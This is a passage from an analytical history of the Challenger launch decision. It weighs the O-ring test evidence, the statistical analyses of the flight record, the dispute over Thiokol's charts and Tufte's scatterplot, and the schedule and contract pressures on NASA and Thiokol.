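Boisjoly based his argument about timing partly on another run with the same equipment. He had asked for the plate to be backed off by only 0.010 inches, to represent what the secondary ring would experience early in ignition, and the ring never lost contact. On this basis he rated the secondary ring a good backup for the first 170 milliseconds and a doubtful one from 170 to 330. He told the Commission that he had felt comfortable about that early period for launches warmer than 51-C.

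Mulloy put the primary ring's move across its groove at 50 to 60 milliseconds after ignition, when the pressure was only about 30 pounds per square inch. At 170 milliseconds the pressure was about 200, and the joint had opened by no more than two or three thousandths of an inch. By these figures, a normal ring had about 110 milliseconds to spare. Under Thompson's shorter limit of 100 to 125 milliseconds, it had between 40 and 75.

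Boisjoly expected the cold to use up the time available for the O-ring to seal, and he described what would follow as a race between sealing and eroding. Nobody could say how many milliseconds the cold would delay the seal.

### The ground firings

Thiokol had fired four full-size motors on test stands in Utah with their O-rings at calculated temperatures of 47°F to 52°F. All four were colder than 51-C, and none had blow-by. Mulloy later gave the range for the development and qualification motors as 40°F to 85°F, without saying what the temperatures referred to. These were probably air temperatures, because Kilminster said the air had been colder than the ring in the 47°F firing. Kilminster also confirmed that Thiokol had never tested the joint below 47°F.

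Neil Armstrong, the Commission's vice chairman, asked why Thiokol had then proposed a limit of 53°F and not 47°F. Mason answered that workers assembled the test motors horizontally, which disturbed the putty, so they went inside afterwards and packed it by hand. This might have filled holes that would let hot gas reach the ring in a flight motor. Workers couldn't easily do the same in a flight motor because they would have had to remove the igniter and climb down inside.

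Thiokol's engineers therefore gave the firings little weight, while Hardy counted them as evidence that temperature did not cause blow-by. The engineers were right to be wary, because the joint had been specially prepared for the test. But the disagreement hardly affected the decision to launch. Even taken at face value, the firings would have lowered Thiokol's limit by only six degrees, leaving it 18 degrees warmer than the forecast for Challenger's rings.

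### Two gas tests at 30°F

Only one set of gas-pressure tests came close to the forecast temperature. After 51-C, Thiokol designed a rig to find out how gas had got past the rings. The rig was ten inches across, compared with 146 for a real joint, but the ring's thickness, the grooves and the gap were full size. The engineers first blew gas between the two rings to position them, as the leak check did. They then raised the pressure on the motor side from zero to 900 pounds per square inch in 600 milliseconds, much as ignition would. They did this twice at 30°F and twice at room temperature, with argon as a tracer, and found no leak.

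Mulloy took the two cold runs to indicate that a ring would seal at 30°F before the joint rotated. They were probably the best evidence anyone had for launching. Boisjoly pointed out that the gap in the rig was fixed, but a real joint has barely moved in the period that Mulloy and Hardy cared about.

The rig had not reproduced blow-by, the problem Thiokol built it to study, at 30°F or at room temperature, although 61-A had blow-by at 75°F. Either the leak was too small for the argon method to detect, which worried the engineers enough that they were switching to Freon, or it depended on something the rig lacked. In both cases, finding no blow-by at 30°F was weak reassurance. When a commissioner asked Lund how many tests would be reliable, he said he would "always want more than two".

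### Hard rings and warm joints

Mulloy also relied on proof tests, in which Thiokol had fitted motor segments with rings of harder rubber and filled the segments with pressurised water. Flight rings measured 84 on the standard hardness scale at 50°F and 92 at 30°F, so the proof-test rings, at 90, were about as hard as a flight ring at 35°F. He learned only after the accident that there had been 150 of these tests and that their rings had also been slightly thinner, as cold rings would be.

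These tests addressed the worry that a hard ring would not squeeze into the gap at all. They did not establish how long a cold ring would take to do so. Feynman asked Lund whether the hardness measurements had anything to do with time, and Lund said they didn't. A ring made from a hard compound and used warm may respond faster than a softer one stiffened by cold.

Most of the other tests on Mulloy's list examined damage at room temperature. They included 27 full-scale seal tests with flaws in the grooves or rings, and a burst test in which the secondary ring sealed behind a deliberately damaged primary. Thiokol's charts for the call also included the concern that rings squeezed for up to 1,000 hours at 75°F did not fully regain their shape. Challenger's joints had been assembled for about 28 days, or 670 hours. Hardy answered that motors stacked for more than a year had later fired successfully.

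### The threefold erosion margin

The threefold margin in Kilminster's fax came from a simple division: the 0.125 inches or so missing from the test rings is 3.3 times the 0.038 inches lost on 51-C. (Descriptions of these tests differ: some have the rubber cut away beforehand, while Hardy called them "subscale hot fire tests".)

Erosion had been deeper on the second shuttle flight, in 1981, than on 51-C. A ring on that earlier flight lost 0.053 inches, and Hardy testified that this erosion, the deepest seen, had occurred on a joint at about 70°F. Using that figure lowers the margin to 2.4.

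Hardy had a better version of the argument, one that didn't depend on what had happened on earlier flights. A jet of hot gas coming through a hole in the putty burns the ring only until the gas has filled the space in front of the ring and the pressures are equal. Calculations put the maximum loss at about 0.065 inches, and tests had confirmed this. The ring could survive losing 0.125 inches, nearly twice as much.

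Both versions assume that the ring is already in place. The damaged rings in the tests only had to seal a gap that stayed the same size. The amount of rubber a ring can lose does not determine how long it takes to seat, and even an undamaged ring will leak if the joint opens before the ring has filled the gap. Converting a margin in inches into one in milliseconds would have required knowing how fast hot gas burns a ring that is still moving, and no witness gave a figure.

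The 0.065-inch ceiling on erosion also does not hold for a ring that has not seated, because gas then flows past it instead of into a closed space. Hardy replied that the secondary ring would close off the space behind the primary and stop the flow. He may have been right, but then the erosion margin for a primary ring that seated late depended on the secondary ring working, although the fax listed the margin and the secondary ring as separate reassurances.

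### What "qualified from 40°F to 90°F" covered

Mulloy read the motor's specified range of 40°F to 90°F as applying only to the propellant. He later explained that the specification also required the motor to work in the launch site's natural conditions, which included air at 31°F.

McDonald read the range as covering every part of the motor. *Representation and Misrepresentation* (2002), by Robison, Boisjoly, Hoeker and Young, takes much the same view and describes the launch as below a 40°F certification limit. Mulloy's account of the wording is more detailed and probably correct, but it doesn't help his case much, because a requirement that a motor work at 31°F is not evidence that it does.

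When Sally Ride asked for that evidence, Kilminster said that Thiokol had decided early on not to test over the full temperature range, and had qualified the motor for propellant temperature by analysis. For the seal, it had relied on a military specification that rated the rubber from minus 30°F to 500°F. Arthur Walker suggested that the company had needed a specification for how the ring would work in this joint. Lund agreed, and added that on the night of the launch decision Thiokol had depended on its own data and had not discussed the rubber specification.

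McDonald had suggested to Mulloy that they at least wait until the joint reached 40°F. Mulloy found this illogical, because if the engineering data supported a limit of 53°F, they did not show that 40°F was safe. Rogers replied that 40°F was more logical than 30°F. Mulloy was right that no experiment supported 40°F, but none supported 29°F either, and 40°F was closer to the temperatures Thiokol had tested.

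Mason defended the extrapolation by saying that every flight had taken the program beyond its earlier experience. Ride replied, "The time you go through frontiers is during testing, not during the flights."

### Feynman's ice water and the tests after the accident

At a public hearing on 11 February 1986, Feynman squeezed a piece of O-ring rubber in a small clamp, left it in a glass of iced water and then released it. The rubber did not spring back for several seconds. The demonstration became the best-known moment of the inquiry and made clear to the public that the rubber lost resiliency in the cold.

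Feynman's demonstration added little to the measurements Thiokol and Marshall already had. His rubber was 18 degrees colder than the coldest ring in the plate test, but that ring had already failed to recover in ten minutes. The demonstration also shared the plate test's weakness, because no gas was pushing on the rubber. It showed why a cold ring is slow to recover, but not that Challenger's joint was bound to leak.

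Thiokol's Freon tests in the small rig, finished by 14 February, gave the first laboratory result after the accident. Lund reported no leakage until the temperature fell to around 0°F. If the engineers had known this the night before the launch, it would probably have strengthened the case for launching. But Challenger's joint failed at about 28°F, so how well a seal held in the rig's fixed gap was evidently a poor guide to how it would hold in a real joint.

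Thiokol was by then developing the tests that had been missing from the argument over the launch. Thompson said the company's test machine could now reproduce the joint's actual movement, and that the results confirmed many of the engineers' concerns. Boisjoly described plans to blow hot gas through a full-size joint and to make the gap in the small rig open under pressure. David Acheson, a lawyer on the Commission, asked why the company had not done this from the start. Boisjoly said that room-temperature data had shown no problem and a comfortable erosion margin.

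The night before the launch, Mulloy counted the tight squeeze on Challenger's rings as a point in favor of launching. The squeeze was 0.038 to 0.040 inches, against a required minimum of 0.020, and cooling to 20°F would reduce it by only 0.003. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident later counted the tight fit among the dangers, along with putty that could delay the pressure from reaching the rings. Hardy said that nobody had raised such a delay during the call, and he recalled that Boisjoly had doubted it shortly after the accident. Hardy's confidence in the secondary ring depended on there being no delay. He accepted at the hearing that the secondary ring might not seal if pressure arrived a few hundred milliseconds late.

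Even without these discoveries, Thiokol's own charts for the call showed how far the launch went beyond the testing. They listed the four ground firings and their temperatures, and the coldest was 47°F.

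## The flight record, its statistics and the dispute over the charts

The most awkward evidence Thiokol's engineers faced on the night of 27 January was that flight 61-A had suffered blow-by at 75°F, so cold could not fully explain what they had seen on 51-C.

Shuttles had flown 24 times by then. The boosters from the fourth flight sank, which left 23 pairs for engineers to take apart, each with six field joints. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident later listed the damage beside a joint temperature for each flight. Seven flights came back with damage to a primary ring in a field joint:

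| Flight | Joint temperature | Damaged primary rings | Kind of damage | Leak-check pressure (pounds per square inch) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51-C | 53°F | 2 | Erosion and blow-by on both | 200 |
| 41-B | 57°F | 1 | Erosion | 200 |
| 61-C | 58°F | 1 | Erosion | 200 |
| 41-C | 63°F | 1 | Signs of heat only | 200 |
| STS-2 | 70°F | 1 | Erosion | 50 |
| 41-D | 70°F | 1 | Erosion | 200 |
| 61-A | 75°F | 2 | Blow-by on both, no erosion | 200 |

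The other sixteen flights had no field-joint damage. Their joint temperatures were 66°F, 67°F (three flights), 68°F, 69°F, 70°F (two), 72°F, 73°F, 75°F, 76°F (two), 78°F, 79°F and 81°F. In total, 9 of the 138 primary rings had damage of some kind.

### Two flights that seemed to cancel out

Flights 51-C and 61-A each had two damaged rings, so a simple count does not distinguish them. Boisjoly had answered that the soot on 51-C was darker and more extensive, and Robison and colleagues report that the arcs of soot on 61-A spanned only 30 to 40 degrees, at most half the span of those on 51-C.

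Across the seven flights with O-ring damage, there was almost no linear relationship between temperature and the number of damaged rings (correlation 0.02). The coldest and warmest of these flights each had two damaged rings, and the other five had one each.

But those seven flights can only show how many rings were damaged when at least one was. Finding out whether cold makes damage more likely requires counting the flights without damage too. All four flights at 63°F or below had damage, compared with three of the 19 at 66°F or above. If temperature made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven damaged ones is 1 in 253. The pattern is hard to dismiss, although that figure somewhat overstates the case because the dividing line was chosen after seeing where the damage fell.

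The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident also took seriously a rival explanation, that leak checks at higher pressures could blow holes in the putty through which jets of hot gas could later reach the ring. Until the end of 1983, crews had mostly used 50 or 100 pounds per square inch, and only one field joint had shown damage. They then raised the pressure to 200. The Commission wrote that over half of the missions after the change had field-joint damage, although its table shows such damage on six of fifteen.

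All four cold flights came after the change, so the higher pressure, rather than the cold, might have caused their damage. A fairer comparison is among the fifteen flights checked at 200 pounds, where all four cold flights had damage but only two of the eleven warmer ones did. The odds against that happening by chance are still about 90 to 1. Pressure may well have mattered too, but nobody had flown a cold joint after a low-pressure check, so the flight record can't show whether the old procedure would have protected a cold joint.

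The relationship was also easier to see in field joints than in the boosters as a whole. Each booster also had a joint at the nozzle, where damage was much more common. A NASA exhibit from the inquiry lists erosion on 16 of 57 nozzle joints and 6 of 171 field joints, apparently including ground-test motors. Eleven of the 23 flights had erosion or blow-by at a nozzle joint, and seven of those eleven flew at 67°F or warmer. Engineers had good reason to treat the nozzle joint separately, because its secondary ring had a different, safer design. But anyone who combined the data for all the joints would have seen many problems on warm days.

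### The chance of damage at 31°F

Siddhartha Dalal, Edward Fowlkes and Bruce Hoadley published the best-known statistical analysis in 1989. (Cherry, in *Challenger*, reprints their introduction.) They used logistic regression, a method for estimating the chance of something that either happens or doesn't. Let *p* be the chance that one primary ring suffers damage at a joint temperature of *t* degrees Fahrenheit. The odds of damage are *p*/(1 − *p*), and the model assumes that the natural logarithm of the odds changes in a straight line with temperature:

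ln[*p*/(1 − *p*)] = *a* + *bt*

The model uses the logarithm of the odds because a straight line for *p* itself would eventually give probabilities below 0 or above 1. Fitting finds the values of *a* and *b* that make the observed pattern of damaged and undamaged rings most probable, assuming that the six rings on a flight are independent of each other once the temperature is known.

The answer is *a* = 5.085 and *b* = −0.1156. Simonoff (1999), in *The Flight of the Space Shuttle Challenger*, and *Analysis of the Challenger O-Ring Failure Data* both obtain these values. Each additional degree multiplies the odds of damage by 0.89, a fall of about 11%. The rest is arithmetic:

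| | 31°F | 60°F |
|---|---|---|
| 5.085 − 0.1156*t* | 1.501 | −1.851 |
| Odds of damage (*e* to that power) | 4.49 | 0.157 |
| Chance of damage per ring (odds ÷ (1 + odds)) | 82% | 14% |
| Expected number of damaged rings out of six | 4.9 | 0.8 |

At 53°F the same equation predicts 1.6 damaged rings, and 51-C had two.

Some teaching materials give a different answer because they use a different version of the data. *Analysis of the Challenger O-Ring Failure Data* compares two versions found in statistics textbooks. One reproduces the 1989 result, while the other gives coefficients of 11.66 and −0.216, which imply a 99% chance of damage at 31°F. The author checked both versions against the 1989 paper and the Commission's report and concluded that the first was correct.

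An 82% chance of damage is not an 82% chance of disaster. All nine damaged rings came from flights that returned safely.

### From a damaged ring to a lost shuttle

Dalal and his colleagues put the chance of a catastrophic field-joint failure at 13% or more at 31°F, and about 2% at 60°F. The Committee on Shuttle Criticality Review and Hazard Analysis Audit's *An Improved Critical Item Risk Assessment Procedure* sets out almost the same calculation step by step, as an illustration for NASA of how to estimate risk. Hot gas erodes the primary ring, gets past it, attacks the secondary ring and gets past that too:

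| Step | Chance at 31°F | Chance at 60°F | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gas erodes the primary ring | 0.95 | 0.13 | Logistic regression on erosion alone |
| Gas gets past the eroded ring | 0.292 | 0.292 | 7 of 24 eroded rings |
| Gas then erodes or heats the secondary ring | 0.286 | 0.286 | 2 of 7 joints |
| The secondary ring fails | 0.292 | 0.292 | Assumed equal to the second step |
| **One joint fails** | **0.023** | **0.003** | The four chances multiplied |
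| **At least one of six joints fails** | **13%** | **2%** | 1 − (1 − chance for one joint)⁶ |

The 95% in the first row differs from the 82% calculated earlier because it covers only erosion and heat damage. That leaves out 61-A, whose field joints had blow-by without erosion. Starting from 82% would make little difference to the final answer, which would be 11%.

The second and third steps use data from both field and nozzle joints, because too few field joints had been damaged to use alone. The fourth step had no data, because no secondary ring had ever failed. The Committee on Shuttle Criticality Review and Hazard Analysis Audit left that step's probability for engineers to judge. If it were one in four, the Committee's 90% interval for the chance of losing the flight would run from 1% to 12%. In a student analysis, Jackson reports a figure of 0.292 from the 1989 paper. That figure comes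 from treating an eroded secondary ring like an eroded primary one.

Jackson multiplies the last two chances in this calculation by four expected damaged rings to get a 34% chance of catastrophe. This leaves out the step in which gas has to get past the primary ring. Jackson acknowledges that treating all damage as failure makes the estimate too high.

The main weakness of the 13% estimate is that it includes temperature only in the first step. The Committee found no statistically significant effect of temperature on the second or third step, but its samples were only 24 and 7. The engineers worried mainly about the second step, that a cold ring would seal too late to stop the gas. The field-joint evidence is sparse but consistent with that worry. Both eroded rings on 51-C had blow-by, while none of the five eroded or heated rings on warmer flights did.

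The estimate would rise from 13% to 39% if either gas were certain to get past an eroded ring at 31°F or the secondary ring were certain to fail once gas had attacked it. It would fall towards zero if the secondary ring nearly always held, as Mulloy and Hardy expected. The calculation could not settle the argument about the secondary ring, because its result depended on how reliable that ring was.

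### Twenty-two degrees beyond the coldest flight

No shuttle had flown with its joints below 53°F, so any estimate for 31°F has to extend the curve 22 degrees below the data. Even if the logistic form is right, the data determine its slope only loosely. Simonoff's reported standard errors and other diagnostics imply a 95% confidence interval of about 16% to 99% for each ring's chance of damage at 31°F. At 60°F, inside the range of past flights, the interval is about 7% to 26%.

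The curve also depends heavily on a few flights:

| Flights used | Change in log-odds per degree | Chance of damage per ring at 31°F |
|---|---|---|
| All 23 | −0.116 | 82% |
| Without 61-A | −0.177 | 96% |
| Without 51-C | −0.093 | 66% |

Without 51-C, the temperature effect is no longer statistically significant, and the 95% interval at 31°F widens to between 2% and 99%. The direction of the effect doesn't depend on that flight, since the three next-coldest flights also had damage. But most of the model's information about very cold launches comes from 51-C.

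Then there is the shape of the curve. Draper (1995), in *Assessment and Propagation of Model Uncertainty*, fitted six models to the erosion data. He gave them equal weight to begin with and then adjusted the weights according to how well each model explained the flights:

| Model | Average estimate of erosion per ring at 31°F | Final weight |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic, temperature only | 90% | 29% |
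| Probit (a slightly different S-shaped curve) | 85% | 30% |
| Complementary log-log (a lopsided S-shaped curve) | 97% | 28% |
| Logistic, with leak-check pressure added | 88% | 6% |
| Logistic, with temperature squared added | 54% | 6% |
| No temperature effect | 5% | 0.5% |

The five models with a temperature effect are almost indistinguishable within the temperature range of past flights. They diverge only at colder temperatures, where there are no flight data to test them. Combining all six models gives a 90% interval of 33% to 100% for the chance of erosion, compared with 50% to 100% in the 1989 analysis. Draper calculates that the combined estimate contains about as much information as seeing one joint tested at 31°F, while the 1989 estimate contained about as much as seeing three.

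Michael Lavine had made a similar criticism in 1991, and Draper reports his results. Lavine tried other curves, then dropped the curve and assumed only that joints were independent and that cold never made erosion less likely. Under those assumptions, any probability of erosion from 33% to 100% was equally consistent with the data. The lower limit is 33% because two of six rings eroded at 53°F, so the best estimate for any colder temperature is at least two in six. The data don't determine how much higher it should be.

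Maranzano and Krzysztofowicz (2008), in *Bayesian Reanalysis of the Challenger O‐Ring Data*, argued that logistic regression was the wrong tool for a prediction so far outside the data. In their method, experts agree on a probability of damage and judge how the pattern from past flights would carry over to colder conditions. The model then gives several probabilities of damage, each based on a different assumed strength of the temperature effect, and the decision-maker can choose one or take a lower bound.

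This method makes the reliance on expert judgement clearer, and that judgement is needed because data alone cannot determine a curve beyond the range they cover. The decision would still have been hard, because engineers and managers on the call disagreed about the kind of judgement that experts must supply.

Putting Lavine's range of 33% to 100% through the same four steps gives a 5% to 14% chance of losing the shuttle. Changing the assumptions about blow-by and the secondary ring could alter the estimate much more than the uncertainty about the curve does. Draper also concluded that allowing for more uncertainty strengthened the 1989 paper's case against launching, because it made a high risk of catastrophe more plausible.

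### What 24 safe flights could prove

NASA's managers could cite 24 flights without a loss. If each flight has the same chance *p* of being lost, the chance of 24 safe flights is (1 − *p*)²⁴. Setting this equal to 5% gives *p* = 11.7%. With 95% confidence, the record therefore ruled out only loss rates above about 12% per flight.

Twenty-four safe flights are weak evidence of safety. The Committee on Shuttle Criticality Review and Hazard Analysis Audit put the long-run failure rate of mature solid rocket motors at 1 in 50, or 1 in 25 for a pair. At 1 in 25, a run of 24 safe flights would still happen 38% of the time. In an appendix to the report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, Feynman wrote that some NASA managers put the chance of losing a shuttle at 1 in 100,000, while working engineers put it closer to 1 in 100. Confirming the managers' figure with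 95% confidence from safe flights alone would take about 300,000 flights.

Even the 12% limit applies only if the next flight resembles the earlier ones. Four flights had joints at 63°F or below, and their safe return rules out only loss rates above 53%. No flight had joints near 30°F, so the safe returns put no limit on the risk at that temperature without a further argument about how cold affects the joint.

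### Thirteen charts and one scatterplot

In *Visual Explanations* (1997), the statistician Edward Tufte blamed the engineers' charts. He argued that if they had drawn a single scatterplot of O-ring damage against temperature, "no one would have dared to risk the Challenger in such cold weather". Robison and colleagues quote his argument at length in their reply. One of them, Boisjoly, was among the engineers Tufte blamed, so he was partly defending himself.

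Thiokol had faxed thirteen charts. Tufte cited an earlier count by Frederick Lighthall, who found no figures on O-ring temperature, blow-by or damage in six of them. Of the other seven, six gave either temperatures or damage but did not relate the two. The opening charts described the damage without mentioning temperature. Another chart listed O-ring temperatures for four ground-test motors and flights 51-C and 61-A, along with the forecast for Challenger. The same flight could appear under a NASA number, a Thiokol motor number or a launch date.

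Tufte thought these charts encouraged the comparison with 61-A that so damaged the engineers' case. They gave temperatures for only two of the 24 flights and left out the undamaged flights that would have shown the trend. His own plot included every flight and scored the damage by severity. On that scale 51-C scored 11 and 61-A scored 4, so the two flights no longer looked equivalent.

Accounts of the night often say that the engineers presented a plot of the seven damaged flights. *Case study*, part of an online statistics textbook, says so, and Cherry reprints the 1989 paper's statement that these data played an important part in the discussion. Simonoff says that two Thiokol employees produced the plot only later, to illustrate the reasoning, and that the charts they actually faxed were less informative. He is probably right, because the engineers did not have the temperatures they needed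 to draw the plot.

Robison and colleagues' first objection to Tufte is that the engineers had calculated O-ring temperatures for only two flights, 51-C and 61-A. In September 1985 Boisjoly had listed the data he needed, including the air temperature at each launch, but by January he had received none of it. Calculating a joint temperature also required knowing how long the shuttle had stood on the pad and how the weather had changed. Wujek (1995), in *Challenger O-Ring Data Analysis*, reports that Boisjoly told him the same thing in 1993.

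This is a good defence of the engineers, but not of the organisations they worked for. Nobody could expect Boisjoly to reconstruct 21 missing temperatures in an afternoon, but Thiokol and NASA had a year after 51-C to do it, and the Commission had a table of all the flights within months. A rough plot using air temperatures would presumably have taken much less time, if someone had sent Boisjoly the records.

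Robison and colleagues also accuse Tufte of mixing O-ring temperatures for 51-C and 61-A with air temperatures for the other flights. This looks mistaken, because the Commission's table lists the same 53°F and 75°F for those two flights in a column of joint temperatures for all the flights. The 1989 paper also describes its figures as calculated joint temperatures. The exception is the 31°F for Challenger, which was a forecast air temperature.

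Their objection about blow-by is more important. Tufte thought the engineers should have concentrated on erosion, which was more common and had not affected 61-A's field joints. They reply that he misunderstood the danger, which was that a ring would fail to seal at all, not that it would lose some rubber. Boisjoly was worried about 51-C because gas had passed a primary ring in a field joint for the first time.

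They are right about the engineering, but plotting blow-by alone weakens the statistical case. Only two of the 23 flights had blow-by in a field joint, one at 53°F and the other at 75°F. The scatterplot they say Tufte should have drawn would have shown two affected joints on each of those flights and none on the rest. The trend appears only when the plot includes erosion or the amount of soot that got past the ring.

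Including erosion would have given Mulloy and Hardy an obvious reply, both because they already believed the rings could tolerate it and because the deepest erosion in a field joint had occurred at 70°F. Wujek fitted a straight line to erosion depths and predicted a loss of 0.025 to 0.105 inches at 29°F. He took the width of that range as a reason to cancel, but even its upper end is below 0.125 inches, a loss at which a ring had still sealed in tests.

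Robison and colleagues also say that the damage had looked random to the engineers, affecting different joints and different places on the rings. Their history of the flights makes the temperature pattern look weaker than it was. They list seven troubled flights before Challenger but leave out 41-B and 41-C, which had field-joint damage at 57°F and 63°F, so the list includes only two of the four coldest flights.

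Tufte was right that the undamaged flights belonged in the argument, but his certainty that his plot would have stopped the launch is unjustified. The plot would have answered the point about 61-A much better than Boisjoly's description of the soot did, and it would have made it harder to write that the evidence was "inconclusive". But Kilminster had already conceded in his fax that colder rings would seal more slowly and might let more gas past. The managers recommended launching because they thought the joint could tolerate the delay, and a plot of damage on flights that had all returned safely could not have shown that they were wrong.

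He also undervalues the engineers' clear recommendation not to launch below 53°F. Robison and colleagues explain why they chose that limit. In August 1985, NASA had decided to keep flying while Thiokol redesigned the joint, so the engineers felt they could no longer argue for grounding every shuttle. They argued instead against going outside the conditions already flown, which they could do without proving a trend. The argument initially persuaded Lund and Kilminster without a scatterplot, and Hardy said he would not launch against the engineers' recommendation.

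## Schedule pressure and the burden of proof

Thiokol's managers dropped the 53°F limit without any new measurement of how a cold joint behaves, so investigators asked what else could have influenced them. They found that the shuttle program was struggling to keep to its flight schedule and that Thiokol had a lot of money at stake, but they found no order to launch.

### The schedule for 1986

NASA had promoted the shuttle as a cheap and routine way into space, which it could only be if it flew often. One early plan assumed a launch every week. In 1985 NASA was still projecting 24 flights a year by 1990. The flight dates in the report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident give the actual rate:

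| Year | Flights |
|---|---|
| 1981 | 2 |
| 1982 | 3 |
| 1983 | 4 |
| 1984 | 5 |
| 1985 | 9 |
| 1986 | 15 scheduled |
| 1990 | 24 projected |

Nine flights in a year had already strained the program, and the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident doubted that NASA could have flown 15. NASA's two crew simulators could support no more than 12 to 15 flights a year. Suppliers had delivered only 65 percent of the spare parts NASA needed, so technicians took parts from one orbiter to use in another, including 45 for Challenger before its last flight. Many contract workers at Kennedy had worked weeks of 72 hours or more. During an attempt to launch 61-C on 6 January, the shuttle lost liquid oxygen less than five minutes before the planned liftoff, and fatigue was a major reason.

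Two shuttle flights planned for May 1986 could not slip far, because if either missed its launch period, the planets would not line up again for a year. One was to carry Galileo, NASA's Jupiter probe, and the other Ulysses, a European spacecraft that would use Jupiter's gravity to reach an orbit over the Sun's poles. Challenger and Atlantis were both due to fly that month, so Challenger presumably had one of these missions.

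The deadline had already affected safety decisions. Both spacecraft needed an upper stage called Centaur, whose propellants the crew would have to dump if they turned back to the launch site. NASA granted several safety waivers for Centaur and, because of the rush, left planned safety improvements off the first two stages. After the accident, it set aside more than $75 million to add them. This case, which did not involve the O-rings, is probably the clearest example in the Commission's chapter of a launch date overriding a safety measure.

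The pace of flights affected what reviewers knew about the O-rings. NASA held the top-level readiness review for 51-L on 15 January, while 61-C was still in orbit. Engineers finished inspecting 61-C's boosters on 19 January and found erosion in a field joint that had flown at 58°F, the third-coldest launch so far. *The Challenger Accident* reports that Mulloy's presentation on the 15th listed "No 61-C Flight Anomalies", and takes this as a sign of his confidence in the joint. But the inspection finished four days after his presentation, so he may not have had the results.

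### Five changes of date

NASA first planned 51-L for July 1985, then moved it to November and then to late January because of changes to its cargo. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident traced what happened after that:

| Planned launch | Why NASA moved it |
|---|---|
| 22 January | The late launch of 61-C had pushed back the crew's final simulations |
| 23 January, then 25 January | Mainly work at Kennedy that 61-C had also delayed |
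| 26 January | Forecast of bad weather |
| 27 January | A faulty hatch handle, then crosswinds |
| 28 January, 9:38 a.m. | Two hours' delay for a fire-detector fault and to let ice melt |

A week like that would make most managers impatient, but they were still willing to stop for a bad forecast, a problem with the hatch handle or high winds. On the morning of the launch they waited two hours, and Thiokol had at first suggested waiting only until noon or the afternoon.

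An afternoon launch carried its own safety risk. If an engine failed on the way up, the shuttle might have to land across the Atlantic, where it would already be dark, and the backup site at Casablanca had no equipment for night landings. NASA had moved the launch window back to the morning partly for this reason. But rain and low cloud closed Casablanca at 7:30 on the morning of the launch, and NASA went ahead with only the main site, at Dakar. Waiting until the afternoon would therefore have meant a night landing in such an emergency, but the crew had no backup site in the morning either.

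Waiting a few hours, until the afternoon, would not have satisfied the engineers' later recommendation. McDonald expected afternoon air of 48°F to 50°F, and the joints would have warmed more slowly than the air. The launch would still have required extrapolating beyond past flights, though by less.

### What Thiokol stood to lose

The Presidential Commission concluded that Thiokol had reversed its position "to accommodate a major customer". *The Challenger Accident* adds a motive that the Commission overlooked. Thiokol was the only supplier of the booster motors, its contract was coming up for renewal, and its competitors had lobbied for a share of the work. On 26 December 1985, NASA announced rules for choosing a second supplier. Thiokol would probably have kept much of the work, but it faced competition for the first time and was negotiating with NASA in January 1986, the month of the launch.

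The existing contract also rewarded speed. An incentive fee for saving money and delivering on time could reach 14 percent of the contract's value, while a separate award for safety could reach 1 percent. NASA did not penalize the contractor for O-ring damage on flights that returned safely, and was considering paying it $75 million, close to the maximum incentive fee.

Thiokol's contract gave its managers a reason to want to please Marshall, but this is weak evidence that they changed their recommendation for that reason. The Commission's chronology of the night records no discussion of the contract, and Marshall's managers pointed out that Thiokol faced a large penalty if a motor destroyed a shuttle. A manager who thought only of money and was convinced that the joint would fail would have refused to launch. The contract could have influenced only someone who was unsure about the joint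 and had reasons to prefer the answer that allowed a launch.

The effect of schedule pressure on the evidence is easier to trace. Thiokol had to pay for the joint redesign itself unless it filed a change request for more NASA money, which meant admitting that its design had failed. Work on motors for coming flights took priority over test hardware. The seal task force had five full-time engineers in a company of 2,500, and its manager, Ebeling, began a memo in October with the word "HELP!" On 13 January, Boisjoly noted in his log that resiliency tests he had been expecting since September were due that month. Two weeks later, on the prelaunch call, people asked him for numbers that those tests might have provided.

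The House Committee on Science and Technology's *Investigation of the Challenger Accident* (1986) found that engineers had recognised the joint problem early enough to fix it, and that NASA and Thiokol had put schedule and cost ahead of safety. It blamed unsafe launch operations on the push for 24 flights a year, and accepted that Congress and the Administration had helped to create that pressure. It still thought the fundamental problem was poor technical judgment over several years.

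### The State of the Union rumour

President Reagan was due to give his State of the Union address on the evening of 28 January. Soon after the accident, rumours spread that the White House had pressed NASA to have Challenger in orbit by then, perhaps for a live conversation with the crew, which included the schoolteacher Christa McAuliffe.

The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident questioned everyone with a key part in the launch decision, and all of them denied under oath that outsiders had intervened. People with smaller parts said the same in sworn statements. Investigators also interviewed everyone who would have had to arrange a broadcast link to the State of the Union address, and all of them said none was planned. NASA didn't schedule live conversations in the first 48 hours of a flight, so that crews could get used to orbit. The three telecasts in Challenger's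 flight plan were unrelated to the address.

Sworn denials are only moderate evidence, since people who had given in to pressure might deny it too. The flight plan is better evidence, because NASA made it before anyone had a reason to hide anything. The dates are also evidence against a long-standing plan for a broadcast. Until 23 December, NASA intended to launch on 22 January, and a mission of just over six days would have brought the crew home on the 28th, before the speech.

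The theory also doesn't easily explain why, on the call with Thiokol, Mulloy and Hardy rejected an argument that their superiors had never heard. Pressure from the White House could have made the whole agency hurry, but it would most naturally have reached Moore at NASA headquarters, and he did not know that Thiokol had objected.

The story still circulates. American Heritage's *Did The White House Trigger The Challenger Catastrophe?* (2024) says the launch was "quite possibly" meant as a backdrop for the speech, and notes that nobody has disclosed what last-minute messages the White House may have sent. The possibility of undisclosed messages is not evidence for the story. *5 Things You Might Not Know About the Challenger Shuttle Disaster*, on the History Channel's website, more reasonably concludes that the rumours had no direct evidence behind them and seem to have been politically motivated.

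Politics affected who and what flew. Leonard Nicholson, a manager at Johnson, told the Commission that his office had complained about late changes to missions, but that the political advantages outweighed its objections. When NASA added Congressman Bill Nelson to 61-C about two months before its planned launch, it made room by moving Gregory Jarvis, a Hughes Aircraft engineer, to Challenger's last flight.

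### Two readings of "next April"

Mulloy's question about whether Thiokol wanted him to wait until April is the best-known evidence of impatience. He had just been through a week of postponements, and McDonald remembered him complaining that they might never fly. The House Committee concluded that Marshall managers' first reaction had led Thiokol's managers to discount sound engineering concerns. Mason disagreed, telling the Commission's staff that such comments probably affected the engineers more than the managers, who were used to dealing with people.

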